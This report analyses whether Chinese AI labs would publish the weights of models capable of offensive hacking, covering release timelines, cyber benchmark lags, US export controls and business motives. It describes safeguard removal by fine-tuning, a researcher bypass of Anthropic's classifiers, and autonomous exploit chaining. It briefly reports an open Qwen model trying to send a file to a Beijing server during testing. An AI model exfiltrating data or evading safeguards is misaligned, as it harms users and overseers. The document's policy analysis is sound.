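# Whether Chinese AI labs would withhold frontier models with offensive cyber capability

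## Open weights, hacking ability and what withholding would mean

Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their best AI models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the company's permission. The leading American companies mostly keep theirs private. During 2026, AI models became good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which made the Chinese practice controversial. Would a Chinese company that had just trained a model capable of breaking into well-defended systems publish its weights?

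People have been predicting for almost two years that the answer will soon be no. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, dates the speculation to January 2025, and the releases have gone on regardless. Five companies matter most here:

- DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, set off that speculation with a free and capable reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in steps before it answers.
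- Moonshot AI is the start-up behind the Kimi models.
- Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models.
- Alibaba, a technology giant with a large cloud business, makes the Qwen models.
- MiniMax is a start-up with money from Alibaba and Tencent, according to *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*.

Other labs have also moved toward open weights. Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, now publishes the weights of some of its flagship models, according to the research institute Stanford HAI.

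### Open weights and hosted access

A company can offer hosted access to a model, keeping it on the company's servers while people use it through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other programs), or it can publish the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, counts a model as open-weight once the public can download its parameters, even if the training data stay private. Many companies, including DeepSeek, both offer hosted access and publish weights. Since 3 December 2026, DeepSeek's policy has required a separate approval for each, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

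A company can release a closed model's weights whenever it likes, but it can't recall them once people have downloaded them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month, because deleting its own copy would leave everyone else's in place.

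Most of the safeguards also stay with the provider when someone downloads a model's weights. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards used by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic sets them to block some harmless requests as well, so that a trick that gets slightly past them usually doesn't reach anything dangerous. It also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own machines doesn't run the classifiers, and nobody reviews the logs for misuse.

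A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that training when its weights are released, but users can undo it by training the model further on examples of their own choosing (fine-tuning). Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so developers can at best increase the amount needed. They are more hopeful about leaving dangerous material out of the original training data. This has reduced what some models know about biological weapons, though an attempt with gpt-oss failed. It is unclear whether it could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

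Even after a lab publishes a model, the cost of running it limits who can use it. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert on Interconnects, roughly estimates that a model with eight trillion parameters would need on the order of a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, at something like $10,000 a day. Lambert warns against treating the figure as precise. Someone with only a laptop couldn't run such a model, but a criminal group with money or a small country's intelligence service might be able to. Lambert is generally impatient with alarm about open models, but concedes that hacking may be the point where publishing them becomes hard to defend.

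### What the hacking ability consists of

Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to find software flaws, write code that exploits them and carry out multi-step intrusions. The research group Epoch AI distinguishes between finding a flaw and exploiting it, and an attack requires both. Finding a flaw means noticing that a program mishandles some input, while exploiting it means working out which input makes the program do what the attacker wants.

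A single flaw may give someone with an ordinary account on a shared server only slightly more access than they should have, but an attacker can gain much more by chaining several flaws together. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and chained several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, to give such a user complete control of the machine. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model did this on its own, and the software's maintainers have since fixed the flaws.

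Those maintainers would have wanted the same list of flaws, and a working exploit is a good way to prove that a flaw is serious, so the dangerous skill is hard to separate from the useful one. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say that the model's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised, not from an attempt to train a hacking model. The same improvements made the model better at repairing software. If the same is true elsewhere, a Chinese company that trains the best coding model will also produce a model that can hack, even if it doesn't intend to.

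Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, after a difficult period in which attackers may have it. Repairs take time, and attackers can exploit a flaw before it is fixed. By late May 2026, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) identified checking, reporting and patching them as the bottleneck.

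### What happened in the United States

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said that it didn't plan to make the model generally available. The model's skill at finding flaws was part of the reason, but *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic was most worried about its ability to turn flaws into exploits and join them into complete attacks. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave access for defensive work to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large firms, and to more than forty organisations that maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. It added about 150 more organisations on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

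This was the company's own decision, and the government stepped in later, over a different release. On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5, which was public and had heavy safeguards, and as Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national used either model, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone.

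Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the bypass had turned up a few minor flaws, all of which other public models could find. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that before the directive, the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and had long advised in published guidance that using software remotely is not an export.

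The department restored selected partners' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Access returned on 1 July, and by October Anthropic was offering its strongest cyber abilities to vetted security professionals in three tiers.

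The American order worked because the models ran only on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, which limits the comparison with China. If Anthropic had published the weights at launch on 9 June, the order on 12 June would have stopped very little, and the improved classifier would have protected only the people who chose to install it. A government that wants to keep an open-weight model from spreading has to act before the release. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* notes that Z.ai published its GLM-5.2 model on 13 June, the day after the American order.

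### Four forms of withholding

Withholding here means not publishing a model's full weights when the model is ready, which covers some very different decisions.

The most severe form of withholding is refusal, where the company keeps the model internal or gives it only to government bodies. A milder form is hosted access only. Alibaba did this with the strongest version of Qwen 3.6, then went back to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8. Delay is milder still and can be trivial. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, according to Scientific American. The last form is letting the public download a model after removing some of its abilities.

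Whether a lab has withheld a model can depend on whether "withholding" means refusing to release it or releasing a weakened public version. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that in late 2026 MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model and said it would offer them separately to a limited set of domestic research institutions. That counts as withholding only in the second sense.

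It also matters whether the state forbids a release or the company decides against it, though outsiders may not be able to tell which happened. Webster thinks Alibaba kept Qwen 3.6 on its own servers for business reasons, since a cloud provider earns money when people use its machines. But Chinese developers also talk to regulators regularly and informally, and a company that regulators have discouraged from releasing a model may present the decision as its own. Formal rules would leave clearer evidence of who decided, and one set is being developed in Announcement No. 48, an export-control notice of October 2026.

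### The two predictions

Jordan, one of four writers in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026), argues most forcefully that China will withhold. Openness brings the Chinese state only diffuse benefits, such as goodwill abroad and some pressure on American companies' prices. The harm falls on its security apparatus, which has no interest in sharing hacking tools with strangers and would probably like to keep them for itself. An attacker could also use a Chinese model against China's own networks. Its state-owned firms have a poor reputation for security, and American companies had months to repair their software with Mythos while Chinese ones, as Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* observes, were shut out. Also in July, Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the best models, and analysts who spoke to Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is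 powered by open-weight models*, warned that the rules might soon change.

Those who expect the releases to continue can point out that Beijing let DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 go out even though, Webster argues, it has the power to stop a release. Open models have put Chinese technology into products around the world and helped start-ups find investors and staff. As for the danger to China, the country was already very exposed to American spying and sabotage, and a lesser attacker would need expertise and computing power as well as the weights. American companies will probably encounter any serious unexpected threat first, which gives Chinese officials time to react, perhaps with something narrower than a ban. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment also thinks openness is too useful politically for the Communist Party to drop, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source,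 but not all*. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), though critical, also describes open-weight release as a deliberate Chinese strategy backed by state policy and money.

The second camp has the better record, but that record is limited evidence of how Beijing would treat a model as capable as Mythos. American and British government testers rated the top Chinese models of mid-2026 well behind the best American ones at hacking, so Beijing had only had to decide what to allow for weaker models.

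ChinaTalk puts numbers on its guesses. Its middle scenario is a Chinese version of Glasswing, in which ministries and trusted companies would get the model first and the public would get a limited version later.

| Writer | Open release | Staged access | Kept by labs and the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |

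All four thought an ordinary open release was less likely than not, but only Irene thought secrecy was the most likely outcome. They follow Chinese AI closely, but these are hunches, and they differ widely. The answer may come soon, since Jie Tang, a cofounder of Z.ai, told Elon Musk in June that China would have a model comparable to Mythos before the end of the year.

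## How closely Chinese open models have followed American ones

Tang's promise of a Chinese Mythos before the new year was in line with the pace of the previous two years. Chinese companies have usually published weights that match a closed American model two to ten months after its release, though the measured lag depends heavily on who measures it and what they test. The lag in hacking ability matters most here because it determines when somebody in China has to decide whether to publish a dangerous model. It also affects how useful past releases are as evidence about that decision.

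### The releases since DeepSeek R1

| Model | Announced | Weights available | Size, licence and other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | January 2025 | 671 billion parameters, MIT licence |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | April 2025 | Largest version 235 billion parameters |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | November 2025 | 1 trillion parameters |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | February 2026 | 744 billion parameters |
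| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 | April 2026 | Somewhat over half the size of Kimi K3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | MIT licence |
| Kimi K3 | 16–17 July 2026 | By 30 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion parameters, custom licence |
| Qwen 3.8 | 19 July 2026 (preview) | After the preview | 2.4 trillion parameters |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | By mid-September 2026 | Same base model as GLM-5.2 |
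| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | November 2026 | About 3 trillion parameters, open licence |
| MiniMax M4 | Late 2026 | Restricted public version | Some abilities only for selected Chinese institutions |

*Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), gives the months for most of the earlier releases. Model sizes have grown quickly since then. CodeSOTA lists R1 at 671 billion parameters, and eighteen months later Moonshot announced a model four times as large. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls Kimi K3 by far the largest open-weight model of its time.

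The wait between announcement and download has also grown. R1's weights came out in the month of its announcement, and GLM-5.2's took three days. Moonshot took up to two weeks with Kimi K3, whose weights were live by 30 July (Callahan 2026, *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'*). It promised to release Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights twelve days after the announcement (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Z.ai took longest with GLM-5.3, which it held back for safety work. None of these waits amounts to much withholding, but measuring a lag only up to the announcement understates it for people who wanted to download the model.

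GLM-5.2 came with the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, while TechInformed reports that Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3. The difference matters to companies building products, though criminals can ignore either licence.

### How to compute a lag

Take an open model's score on some test, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and subtract the dates:

lag = (date the open model reached the score) − (date a closed model first reached it)

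yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, does this for every open model that beat all earlier open ones, using an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March, which makes a lag of 3.4 months. DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, had matched Claude 3 Opus only after 9.8 months.

A lag in months can be converted into a difference in ability if one knows how fast the leaders are improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) does this with data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete half the time. It finds that the best open models lag the best closed ones by about 4.4 months. The closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so over that lag it grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about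 1.74. So at any given time, the best closed models can handle tasks about 74% longer than the best open ones can.

The choice of test can change the estimated lag behind American models more than anything else, as DeepSeek V4 shows most clearly. yaroslavvb puts V4-Pro 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. British government testers put it five months behind on short hacking tasks and more than seven months behind on a long simulated attack. The American government's testing centre estimated a lag of about eight months for the April release, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

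How far behind an open model is also depends on when the lag is measured. The model's score doesn't change after release, so the lag grows by a day every day until the next open release. Some published estimates measure the lag at release and others measure it at the time of writing, which explains part of the disagreement below.

### What the hacking tests found

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the AI Security Institute (AISI), is the most careful measurement of the lag in cyber capability. AISI is a British government body that has tested the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. It used two kinds of test. In one, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a flawed website. Eighteen of the tasks suited someone with a technical background and little security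 experience, and eight called for an expert with ten or more years in the field.

The other kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated company network on which the model has to carry out a whole attack without help. On one range, The Last Ones, the attack takes 32 steps through about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model got ten runs.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a model four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. On the range it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap on these two results. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

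AISI trusts the range result less than the task result because it had fewer ranges than tasks, and because a model that stalls halfway may lack hacking skill or may lose track of a long job. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. The open models' lower price also makes the gap less reassuring. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Anthropic model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could make about seventy attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. That would make up for some of V4-Pro's weakness, unless it gets stuck at the same step every time.

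The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, tested GLM-5.2 separately. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model's hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, which is four months older. Two governments using different tests therefore both put the lag at the shorter end of the range.

### Kimi K3 and the joint assessment

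Kimi K3 arrived a week later and looked like a much bigger advance. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Interconnects called it the closest open models had come to the frontier since R1. Uren (2026) had already argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had closed the gap.

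UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 together before its weights were released and published the results on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is given a flaw, has to turn it into a working exploit, and earns credit for each stage it reaches. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

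| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | None | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American average on ExploitBench is from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 did clearly better than GLM-5.2 but clearly worse than the American leaders. The gap with the leaders was largest at the final stage, where K3 never succeeded. Anthropic's main worry about Mythos Preview was its ability to turn flaws into exploits, and by that standard K3 was not at Mythos's level.

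K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own once someone had given it access. Its safeguards did not prevent these attempts. However, the range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it is easier to attack than a well-run network.

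The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help with hacking from those models than the table's right-hand column suggests. The assessment was also preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, the testers could run only some of their tests, and K3's overall cyber rating depends on ExploitBench alone. They did not say how many months K3 lags behind the American models.

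### Autumn 2026

Epoch AI's own estimate, published on 16 October, combines several security benchmarks into one scale, the Cyber ECI. GLM-5.3 scores 160, which places it between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165) (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch concludes that the best open model trails closed ones by six to seven months. By the time of the estimate, the leading closed models had reached 171. Epoch warns that some scores come from only a few tests.

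Epoch's figure is not evidence that the gap widened over the summer. It is longer than AISI's four to seven months, but Epoch counts back from October, and Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Counting from the announcement, the lag was four to five months.

The newest measurement, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports results from three new ranges with stronger defences, including real-time antivirus software, and concludes that the gap has "broadly held". Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights from November, a gap of about five months.

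AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi finished one range in three of ten tries and Mythos 5 in two. Ten tries are too few to establish that the models perform comparably. A model that succeeds half the time in the long run would still finish two or fewer tries in about one of every eighteen sets of ten, so the models' real abilities could differ a good deal in either direction. Neither model finished the hardest range, which might otherwise have shown a difference between them.

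### Why the general lag is often shorter

Most estimates of the lag in general ability are smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December, using scores from Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

Part of the difference arises because some tests are public. A developer can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and the questions can end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by roughly four to six months on 9 public benchmarks and eight to ten months on 8 private ones. Much of the government testers' material is private, so their tests should show longer lags even if hacking were no harder to catch up on than anything else.

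Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may be another cause. It is a cheap way to catch up, but American providers block many answers about hacking, so a Chinese company that collects their models' output gets plenty of good code but few good exploits. The Decoder suggests this as a reason for K3's poor showing. It would explain why K3 came third on a general index yet never completed an exploit. This remains a hypothesis, though, and Z.ai and Moonshot still improved quickly at hacking within months.

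Long attacks also magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose one model gets each step right 97% of the time and another 94%, and a single mistake ends a 32-step attack. The better model finishes about 38% of its attempts and the weaker one about 14%. Real models can retry a step, so the real effect is smaller, but two models that look almost equal on short questions can still be far apart on a range. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern, with a lag of four months on short tasks and nearly seven on the range.

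Chinese models don't always lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind American models in general ability, where it matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, but only four months behind in hacking. Z.ai's models may be unusually good at security work. It may also matter that CAISI ran both comparisons itself, while most claims of a longer cyber lag compare one group's cyber tests with another group's general index.

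### When an open Mythos was due

Adding each lag to Mythos Preview's announcement date, 7 April 2026, gives a rough forecast of when an open-weight model would match it.

| Lag | Expected date |
|---|---|
| 93 days (Raschka, general ability) | 9 July 2026 |
| 4 to 7 months (AISI, cyber) | 7 August to 7 November 2026 |
| 6 to 7 months (Epoch AI, cyber) | 7 October to 7 November 2026 |
| 6 to 12 months (Amodei's forecast) | 7 October 2026 to 7 April 2027 |

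The last row is the forecast that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made in May 2026. Counting from May instead of April moves the window a month later.

In July there was good reason to distrust this kind of calculation. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI had estimated the four-to-seven-month lag by matching open models to closed ones released before those jumps. AISI said the result was "not predictive" of whether open models would make the same jump. If the jump had depended on something Chinese companies lacked, such as far more computing power, the lag could have grown to a year or more.

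The lag didn't grow much. The estimate based on the general lag was too early, because Kimi K3 was still too weak in July. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold, which would put the crossing about four months after the April announcement, or five counting to the release of the weights. On Epoch's index, though, GLM-5.3 is slightly below Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges, so if Mythos 5 (June) was at least as good as Mythos Preview (April), an open equivalent of Mythos Preview was available by November at the latest. The estimates based on the two cyber lags held up well, while only the early end of Amodei's window was right.

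Lambert's reasons for expecting a slower arrival concerned harm more than test scores. One was that a very large model is expensive to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has only about three trillion parameters, so by Lambert's rough arithmetic it would need around forty H100 chips, at perhaps $4,000 a day. That weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because a casual attacker still can't pay that for long.

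Lambert also argues that an exploit is only one of several steps in an attack. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a Firefox user's computer, but an attacker would still have to get somebody to visit the page. Lambert thinks even a leaked Mythos would have sped up existing trends in cybercrime more than it would have created a new kind of danger. Lambert largely stands by this view but wrote "I'm nervous about it" because of a run of serious software flaws disclosed in October. If Lambert is right, Beijing would have less reason to stop a release, and a Mythos-level score would be a poor guide to which models it would block.

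### What the past releases can prove

Past releases fit two hypotheses about what comes next. Under "always publish", a model's hacking ability doesn't affect the decision to release it. Under "publish up to a threshold", the companies or the state allow releases freely until models become too dangerous. Both hypotheses predict the release of R1 and nearly everything else on the list up to the summer of 2026.

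Such releases prove little, as an example with made-up but reasonable numbers shows. Suppose the two hypotheses start at even odds, and under either one a model below the threshold has a 95% chance of being published, with the other 5% allowing for business reasons to withhold it. Under "publish up to a threshold", a model above the threshold has only a 5% chance.

| What happened | Probability under "always publish" | Probability under "publish up to a threshold" | Belief in "always publish" afterwards |
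|---|---|---|---|
| Eight releases, all below the threshold | 66% | 66% | 50% |
| Eight releases, with a 10% chance that at least one was above it | 66% | about 60% | 53% |
| One release with a 50% chance of being above it | 95% | 50% | 66% |
| One release certainly above it | 95% | 5% | 95% |

If the eight releases in the timeline, from R1 to Qwen 3.8, were all below the threshold for withholding, they don't change the odds, and more releases like them wouldn't either. They change the odds slightly if there was some chance that the threshold was lower than anyone thought, since publication then rules out the lowest possible thresholds. That chance was small for most of the eight. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model of November 2025, it found only a modest improvement on an older DeepSeek model, particularly in hacking, so nobody had much reason to stop its release.

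One probably dangerous model is stronger evidence than all eight. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are therefore the first to provide much evidence, so the uncertainty about their test scores matters a great deal. Someone who trusts Epoch's index might give GLM-5.3 even odds of having crossed a Mythos-level threshold and move to 66%, while someone who agrees with Lambert would move much further.

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether it has the threshold that the table assumes, or where it would be. If Beijing's threshold is well above Mythos, even Kimi K3.1 Pro falls below it, and its publication proves as little as R1's did. The list of releases is also a biased sample, because it can't include a model that a company trained and never mentioned. Every release down to GLM-5.3 came before Announcement No. 48 changed the rules, so a company that published freely in August could face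 a different decision with its next model.

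## Why Chinese companies publish weights, and when business reasons make them stop

Alibaba published the weights of its best model, Qwen3.8-Max, in August 2026, but in November it released the successor, Qwen4-Max, with hosted access only (Stan 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba runs a large cloud business, which gives it a commercial reason to keep models closed, and it was keeping flagship models closed long before anyone worried about a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. The Qwen4-Max release is therefore weak evidence that China has begun to withhold dangerous models.

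### What a company gains by publishing

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed. It drew so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, according to the technology blog Interconnected (not Lambert's Interconnects). Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that those later models were cheap and good at coding. The New York Times put the release of Kimi K3 on its front page in July 2026.

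This attention helps a start-up raise money and hire. Chinese AI researchers also tend to like openness for its own sake. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Lily Ottinger recalls researchers in China saying that openness was "in our blood", because they had learned from open-source software and wanted to give back. In the same discussion, Aqib Zakaria suspects that some companies would rather close their models and that Xi Jinping's praise of openness in July was partly a warning not to.

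ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* observes that an open model creates more buzz than a closed one nobody wants to pay for. By the same logic, a company needs that buzz less once its model is good enough to charge for.

Open weights also help labs win customers who won't send confidential data to an outside server, especially one that a Chinese company controls, because these customers can run the model on their own machines. But Willison, in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, quotes Lambert's view that many companies can't use Qwen or DeepSeek even on their own premises, because nobody can rule out that the models would put backdoors in the code they write. In October 2026, the AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test.

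The remaining reason is a shortage of chips. American export controls have limited Chinese labs' access to advanced chips since 2022, and a lab needs the same chips to serve customers and to train its next model. Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups in the rush after K3's launch. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve the model on chips they have already bought. An analyst interviewed in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* says this unlocks "all that extra compute capacity", though chip limits don't fully explain the Chinese preference for openness.

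Alibaba has the best adoption figures. It said in August 2026 that people had downloaded Qwen models more than three billion times to date and built over 300,000 models from them. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives three billion as the figure for the past six months alone, which is probably a mistake, because Qwen had already passed a billion downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by January, according to AI Central. Downloads also overstate the number of users, since one company's automated systems can fetch the same files many times.

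Alibaba expects those downloads to bring in cloud customers. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, argues that developers who use a free Qwen model on their own computers will also need to rent machines once they have a product to run. Wu said on the August earnings call that cloud revenue from outside customers had risen 45% in a year (transcribed in Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*). In May Alibaba Cloud put the expected annual recurring revenue of its model and application services at more than 10 billion yuan, about $1.4 billion. It is unclear how much of this revenue comes from people who first tried a free model.

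### What a company loses

The largest drawback of publishing weights is that other companies can sell the model too. A lab pays for the training, and then a cloud company with plenty of chips can download the weights and compete with the lab for customers. The chief executive of Kingsoft Cloud, a Chinese rival of Alibaba's, says in Webull's *Kingsoft Cloud Hldgs Q2 2026 Earnings Call* that open models are creating "significant opportunities for neutral cloud providers", and reports record quarterly revenue of 3.07 billion yuan, up 31%.

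Training costs have grown with model size. Moonshot is also heading for a stock market listing, and its new shareholders will expect revenue, not just the fame that was enough for patient investors when the company was young.

Companies that own a cloud have the most to lose by publishing weights, because they can serve customers on their own machines and sell them other services. Tencent offers its flagship Hunyuan models only through its own cloud, and ChinaTalk groups Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 with them. Baidu has, however, published the weights of some other flagships.

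### Charging for open weights

Moonshot tried to keep the benefits of publishing weights while still making money from the model. The licence on its *Kimi-K3* page lets anyone download, run and modify the model, but a company that sells access to AI models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any twelve months. Almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds that threshold. A business of any size that uses K3 only internally pays nothing. Consumer products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3".

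Moonshot asks hosts for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to a source in *Alibaba Plans To Charge Big Users of Its Next Open-Source AI Model*, a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle. The American cloud company DigitalOcean confirmed that it had an agreement, and the Chinese firm Chinasoft disclosed one in a regulatory filing. Willison (2026) found seven hosts already selling K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, mostly at the same price of $3 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The licence may have contributed to the similar prices, since a host that owes Moonshot a share of its revenue has less room to cut them.

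Some made-up costs show why the deal suits Moonshot better than Alibaba. Suppose that serving a model costs 60 cents for every dollar that customers pay. A company that serves the model itself keeps 40 cents. If a host serves it, the company gets 30 cents and uses none of its own chips. Publishing therefore pays if the hosts sell at least $1.33 worth for every dollar of sales that the company loses to them:

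0.30 × (hosts' sales) > 0.40 × (own sales lost)

Moonshot was turning customers away, so it lost few sales to other companies that hosted its models. Alibaba could have served many of those customers itself and also sold them storage and databases.

Alibaba nevertheless adopted a similar licence for Qwen3.8-Max in August. The licence has a threshold of $50 million in twelve months and also covers companies selling an "AI work assistant", according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows free commercial use.

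The weights are still public under these licences, but the licences make the revenue easier for Washington to cut off. Interconnected points out that an American host could previously download a Chinese model without dealing with its maker, and that it was unclear whether courts would let the government forbid this. A host with a contract is doing business with a Chinese company, which the Commerce Department can block more easily. If the department did so, Moonshot would lose one of its reasons to publish, though it could drop the clause and give the model away as before.

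### Alibaba's changes of course

| Date in 2026 | Model | What Alibaba did |
|---|---|---|
| April | Qwen 3.6 | Hosted access only for the Max version; published the weights of a 27-billion-parameter version |
| Spring | Qwen3.7-Max | Hosted access only |
| 12 August | Qwen3.8-Max | Published the weights under a revenue-share licence |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | Hosted access only |
| By 4 December | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Published the weights |

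Alibaba uses the name "Max" for its strongest models. It had published many smaller Qwen models since 2023, but customers could use the Max line only through an API, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*. Alibaba followed its usual practice in April when it kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model on its own servers and said it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes".

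Alibaba was also reorganising its AI group around models it could sell. According to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report, Alibaba put Zhou Jingren, a former top executive of the cloud business, in charge after disagreements over strategy and the departure of senior Qwen team members. This fits well with Webster's view that Alibaba closed the model for business reasons. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that the next flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, also stayed closed.

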